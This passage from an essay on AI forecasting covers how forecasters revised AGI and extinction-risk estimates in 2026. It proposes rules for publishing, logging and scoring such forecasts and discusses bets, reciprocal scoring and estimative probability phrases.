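The public record partly supports him. Early in the year Anthropic reported that AI had doubled the output of its median heavy user on staff, by the staff's own estimates. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that by spring the leading companies' revenue was growing at an annual rate of 8x, up from 4.7x in 2025 and 3.2x in 2024. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research, and concluded that the company had not adequately supported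 it. The review was a warning about how little anyone could rule out, but it did not measure acceleration.

Readers had reason to discount Anthropic's figures. When *wunan's shortform* drew attention to the staff survey on a forum, one commenter replied, "I basically just don't believe it", and pointed to METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. An outside group with access to internal data could therefore provide evidence that the company's own statements could not. Davidson wrote that the speed-up was much larger than he had realized.

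Mowshowitz also asked, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" By the martingale property, anyone who already expected METR to find that progress had doubled should hardly have changed their forecast when it did. Under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance, so a big revision was the right response to the report. If Lifland and colleagues were late, their mistake was in the August forecast, when they heavily discounted an internal survey in which Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at 4x.

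Tadepalli makes the opposite complaint, that people are revising too quickly and that their revisions are "suspiciously asymmetric". Some asymmetry is what a Bayesian would expect after a surprise. Suppose a forecaster in August gave a 30% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2028, saw a 4% chance that METR would report a speed-up of 1.7x or more, and would have gone to 60% if it did. For the average to stay at 30%, all the other possible findings together had to leave the forecaster at

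(30% − 0.04 × 60%) / 0.96 = 28.75%.

The report of fast progress changed this person's estimate by thirty points, while a report of slow progress would have changed it by about one. Both changes fit the same August forecast, so the difference in size is not by itself a sign of bias.

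## Rules that would make published estimates informative

Readers misunderstood many of these forecasts because the forecaster had left something out or published it somewhere else. Eight rules would prevent most of the confusion. Forecasters could follow them without understanding AI any better, but each rule has a drawback for the forecaster.

### What to publish with the number

A forecaster should name the event, the deadline and the condition in the same sentence as the number. Christiano gave his November estimates partly in a lecture and partly in an interview, and a journalist merged them into a 50% chance of takeover within about a year. Naming all three makes the sentence clumsy, and an event narrow enough to check may not be the one people care about. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable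 to inform policy* (2024). More than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus had put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy.

A forecaster should also publish a full distribution, or at least two dated probabilities. Erdil's median of 2040 did not show the one-in-five chance he gave to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and newspapers compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with later medians. A forecast such as "20% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2040" would prevent both problems. The forecaster would then have to defend a second number, which may also make the forecast look more exact than it is.

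A forecaster who uses a formal model should publish its output beside their personal judgement and name whoever chose the inputs. Reporters credited Kokotajlo with dates that a website had calculated from Lifland's settings. A forecaster who publishes both numbers loses some authority, because readers can see how much the forecaster distrusts the model.

Forecasters should also disclose their interests. Christiano had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement but said so publicly only when a commenter asked. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, discloses the author's job at Metaculus in one line at the top. Disclosure does give opponents an excuse to skip the argument, and readers still have to guess how much the interest affected the estimate.

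### Recording a change

The AI Futures Project compiled its history of forecasts in January 2026, after newspapers got the dates wrong. By then Lifland had forgotten why he moved his median in mid-2024. A forecaster who keeps a public log can record each change the same day, in a few minutes, with the old number beside the new one. The drawback is that critics will find every past mistake on one page, such as Musk's forecast of 2025 next to his later forecast of 2026.

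In each entry, the forecaster should give the reason for the change and say whether their belief or the definition of the event changed. When the definition changes, they should also give a final estimate under the old one. Greenblatt did this when he switched milestones in April 2026, but the AI Futures Project did not when it changed its rule on slowdowns that August. The final estimate takes extra work on an event the forecaster no longer finds useful.

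The log is also a good place to correct misquotations. Shlegeris's 20% estimate circulated in two languages under Christiano's name, and a dated entry from either man would have given later reporters a source to check. But a correction takes time, repeats the error to people who hadn't seen it, and may never reach those who had.

### Saying in advance what would change the estimate

Forecasters can explain almost any result after seeing it. Christiano guarded against this with his olympiad forecasts, but Kokotajlo specified only the direction of the change in his revenue test, so he could choose its size later.

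Good tests are hard to find. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for plausible events that would change it substantially. They turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters rate how much they expected to learn from each. A question scores badly if the event would raise someone's estimate by forty points but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, or if the event is likely but would hardly change the estimate.

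Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. One of the best asked whether AI systems would take over administrative power in some country by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of its people for more than a year. It reached 3.55% of the highest possible score, while the best of the popular questions reached 0.28%. Even a good indicator therefore settles little of the disagreement about extinction. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, whereas the experts also valued questions about alignment, so a test that would persuade the forecaster may not persuade the audience.

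The process is expensive, as McCaslin and colleagues admit. A small organization could manage one or two indicators per estimate.

### A vague statement rewritten

Suppose the head of a small nonprofit says, "AGI is coming soon and may well kill us." The sentence has no definition, date or probability, and nothing that happens in the next decade could prove it wrong. A version that follows the rules might read:

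> I made these estimates on 1 December 2026. I define AGI as AI that could do at least 95% of fully remote jobs as well as the people now doing them, at no greater cost. I give it a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 60% chance by the end of 2035. If it arrives by the end of 2035, I see a 15% chance that AI kills more than half of all people within ten years of AGI's arrival. These figures assume that nobody halts development for more than six months. My model gives 35% by the end of 2028, but I went lower because it leaves out chip shortages. I see a 25% chance that METR's time horizon at 80% success passes 40 hours by 1 December 2027. If it does, I expect to raise my 2028 figure to about 40%. Otherwise, I expect to cut it to about 20%. My nonprofit raises money by warning about AI. I have published no earlier figures.

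A reader can now multiply 60% by 15% to get a 9% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and most people die within ten years of it. The reader can also check that the promised revisions fit today's figure:

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%.

A year later, the same person might write:

> 1 December 2027. I now put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 35%, up from 25%, and by the end of 2035 at 65%, up from 60%. METR's time horizon passed 40 hours in September. I had said I would raise the 2028 estimate to about 40%, but I stopped at 35% because the new systems still fail at jobs that last for months. My model gives 45%. If AGI arrives by the end of 2035, I put the chance of mass death at 20%, up from 15%. Most of that change is a new definition, because I now count the deaths of more than a tenth of people instead of more than half. On the old definition I would say 17%. My assumption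 about halts and my interests have not changed. In March a newspaper reported the 15% as the chance that AI kills everyone, but it was the chance that AI kills most people if AGI arrives.

The forecaster has broken a promise here by stopping at 35%, but readers can see that and judge the excuse. The new statement is longer than the nine-word original, and few newspapers will print it in full, so the forecaster can supply a short version for quotation, such as "25% by the end of 2028, if nobody halts development".

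### Scoring, and why it fails for extinction

The 2028 forecast will eventually have a Brier score, twice the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If AGI arrives in time, the original 25% scores

2 × (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125,

and if it doesn't,

2 × 0.25² = 0.125.

Under this scoring rule, where lower is better, someone who believes the probability is 25% expects an average score of 0.375 if they report 25%. They would expect 0.42 if they reported 10%, and would get 0.5 whatever happened if they reported 50%. Tournaments use the rule because honest reporting gives forecasters their best expected score.

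The usual way of scoring revisions is to average the errors over all the days a question was open. Murmann, Beisemann and colleagues object in the International Journal of Forecasting that this ignores timing. A forecaster who said 35% in the first year and 25% in the second would get the same score as one who said 25% and then 35%, although the first was closer to the truth when less information was available. They propose scores that take into account when each forecast was made.

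No such adjustment works for a forecast of extinction. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to calculate the score, so forecasts can be scored only if people survive. In that case a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score however great the danger was, and a person who believes the risk is 25% would score best by reporting 0%. Survivors of a takeover, or of an event that killed most people, could in principle score the forecast, but the forecaster may have to wait decades for the result. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concluded that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

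Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other questions wouldn't reveal who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

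That calculation assumes that few of the questions are about rare events. A test made up entirely of rare events would work much faster. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a forecaster who says 1% for one-in-a-million events would soon look suspicious. But the test would still use events unlike AI, and most of the catastrophe estimates in the cases above are well over 1%.

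### Short-range indicators

One substitute is to score forecasters on nearer questions and trust the most accurate ones on later questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve.

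Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and subject experts gave them 24.6%. For AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the average individual did no better than simply predicting no change.

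People who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. Superforecasters underrated the speed of AI, but this explains only part of their optimism. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report that, in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% even assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Their unconditional figure was 0.225%. With the same assumption, experts went from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

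Scores on near-term predictions are therefore good evidence about a forecaster's timelines but poor evidence about their p(doom). Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, for example, is good evidence about his timelines.

### Bets

A bet makes it expensive to exaggerate, but a bet on extinction only works if the optimist pays first, as Caplan did with Yudkowsky. In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how this differed from any other loan. Another commenter thought the main uncertainty was whether both men would remember to settle in 2030. The pessimist has to spend the early money to benefit from it, but the optimist will trust him only if he keeps enough to repay double, which ties up more money than he received.

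Larger stakes don't solve this. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar bet on extinction by the end of 2027 with Colbourn, who also took Caplan's second bet. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and saw about a 90% chance of doom once it arrived. His opponent put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. On terms like Caplan's, someone who put the total risk at 20% could also take the optimist's side, so taking that side doesn't show whether a person is moderately worried or a complete sceptic. In the discussion of the bet, Colbourn said he had accepted an earlier deadline than he liked so that the bet would go ahead.

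*You can't really bet on doom* lists further obstacles. A person can be right about the catastrophe and still lose the bet because they predicted it two years too early, and anyone who spends their pension to prove a point may look less credible to the officials they want to persuade. The essay recommends betting on intermediate events instead.

One such bet dates from August 2026. The terms, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), concern whether US economic output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. MacAskill's side comes out ahead on average if the probability is above

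60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%.

The bet counts growth only from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump won't trigger a payment. Official statistics can settle it, both sides can expect to be alive to collect, and the sums are large enough that losing would hurt. But because the bet is on growth, someone who thinks AI will make everyone rich should take the same side as someone who thinks it will make everyone rich and then kill them.

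### Reciprocal scoring

For questions about the years after 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong records into separate groups and score each person by the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median.

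They explain why this might produce honest answers with a simple model. Let θ be the truth, *f* a person's forecast, *f̄* the average forecast of the others, and *C*(*e*) the cost of effort *e*. The person tries to maximize

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*),

where α is how much they care about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best *f* is a weighted average of their guess about θ and their guess about *f̄*. If they expect the others to be unbiased and to work hard, both guesses are the same number, namely their own best estimate. A bigger prize then buys more effort.

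In an experiment with 1,284 people and ten questions about topics such as the weather and oil prices, people under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people under the Brier score. Their median errors were 0.52 and 0.53 standard deviations, respectively, below the average error of an unscored control group, whose median was 0.34 below. The Brier group did slightly better when forecasting full ranges of outcomes. The result is encouraging, but the reciprocal scoring group was trying to match a panel of superforecasters who could win money for being right about the real outcomes, whereas no group forecasting extinction has an outcome to aim at.

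Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss four ways the method can fail. Forecasters may expect their colleagues to be biased and copy the bias, ignore private information that the others lack, put in little effort, or collude. They propose large teams as a solution to the second problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't solve the problem for AI companies' secrets, so under this rule a forecaster who had seen the evidence METR redacted would earn more by ignoring it.

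The median superforecaster in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Among the fifth of each group who best predicted other people's answers, the medians fell to 0.088% and 0.24%. If people who predict others' answers well also forecast events well, this is a reason to worry less. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that these reciprocal scores identify good forecasters almost as well as real outcomes do, at least on questions whose outcomes are known. But only five experts were in that top fifth, and superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so their scores may have measured how well they know each other.

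### Words with agreed meanings

A reader of the AI Futures Project's history suggested that future updates use standard phrases, and pointed to "words of estimative probability". The term comes from Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst. In 1951 Kent's office warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, while colleagues who had approved the wording turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%. In 1964 he proposed a fixed scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses another:

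| Kent's phrase | Kent's range | IPCC phrase | IPCC range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The IPCC's scale, which assigns probability ranges to phrases such as "likely", would have helped readers in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027, which means at least 66% on that scale. Kokotajlo later described full automation of AI research that year as "slightly more likely than not", and the scale defines "more likely than not" as above 50%. MIRI's phrase "uncomfortable ruling out" cannot be converted to a probability on any scale.

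Agreeing on what probability phrases mean doesn't solve the problem alone. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, readers of IPCC sentences interpreted these phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase. A forecaster who prints the range needs the phrase mainly for headlines.

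The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's probability, based on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. AI forecasters could do the same. This would distinguish an estimate of "15%, on limited evidence and with low agreement" from a forecast of a 15% chance of rain.

### The case against publishing such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor would see this last addition as an admission that a number isn't enough by itself. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a bare probability isn't one. A forecaster can justify a number with past data, theory or judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction by AI.

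Insurers have data on thousands of similar drivers, but nothing resembles the arrival of superintelligence. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, and neither has much to do with whether anyone can build superintelligence or control it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low risk, which would describe today's technology rather than the kind people fear. Physicists can use theory to infer how often large asteroids hit from how often small ones do, but nobody has an equivalent theory for technology and politics.

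That leaves judgement as the basis for estimates. In the 2022 tournament, estimates from the least worried superforecasters and the most worried AI experts still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had materially changed the other's views. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people mostly report the beliefs they arrived with. They also expect those beliefs to favor high estimates, since people who fear AI are more likely to join the field, and in some circles a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Officials then misread the results, as when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

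Much of this is right, and it is a strong reason not to put anybody's p(doom) into a cost-benefit calculation, but a weaker reason not to publish one. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't want forecasters to stop. They want every forecast to come with its method and evidence, which is close to what the rules above require. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, where a track record is informative, so their argument doesn't rule out most of the timelines in these cases. Hickman similarly defends probabilities as a way to hold people accountable for their predictions about AI progress.

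Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice is harder to defend. They reject restrictions on AI development and favour measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader asked why, given the uncertainty, policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. They replied in a note that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, and people who think companies should bear the burden when a danger is unproven will not share it.

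Another reader argued that a "no effort" condition is harder to define for AI than for climate change. Climate scientists can describe a future without any effort to cut emissions, but AI companies work on control anyway because customers want products that obey them. Christiano had admitted a similar problem with his own "no effort" figures. Forecasters can reduce the ambiguity, but not remove it, by conditioning on something observable, such as a six-month halt.

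Published estimates can also look more precise than they are. Comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a survey of the public in which people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave a risk of extinction six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but had not tested it. Printing a number both ways, as the invented forecaster did with "15% (about 1 in 7)", is easy. Stating the likely error helps more. Christiano warned that his figures had half a significant figure, which meant that readers should ignore a move from 22% to 25%. Replacing numbers with words would hide the imprecision without reducing it, as Kent's colleagues discovered.

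The last objection is that forecasters who admit changing their minds will face ridicule, so rules like these will punish honesty and encourage others to stay vague. The cases partly support this. The AI Futures Project explained its revisions more fully than anyone else and got a week of misleading headlines, and at least one reader trusted it less afterwards. Yudkowsky, who refuses to give dates, avoids that treatment. Careful wording can also make forecasters less persuasive. Wennerberg, writing the day after the November forecast, believed the forecasters were sincere but thought their dry, qualified prose and charts made it hard for them to convince others of that.

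These are anecdotes, and a search found no study of how audiences treat AI forecasters who revise. The closest evidence comes from weather forecasting. In a 2020 experiment, the psychologists Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn showed people original and updated snowfall forecasts and asked them to decide whether to close schools. Forecasts that turned out wrong lowered trust, but updates that contradicted the original slightly raised it, perhaps because they alerted people to the uncertainty. Adding probabilities reduced the loss of trust from errors and led to better decisions. A snowfall forecaster who revises can be proved right within days, but someone who moves a date for AGI from 2028 to 2030 may face years of headlines about the change before that can happen.
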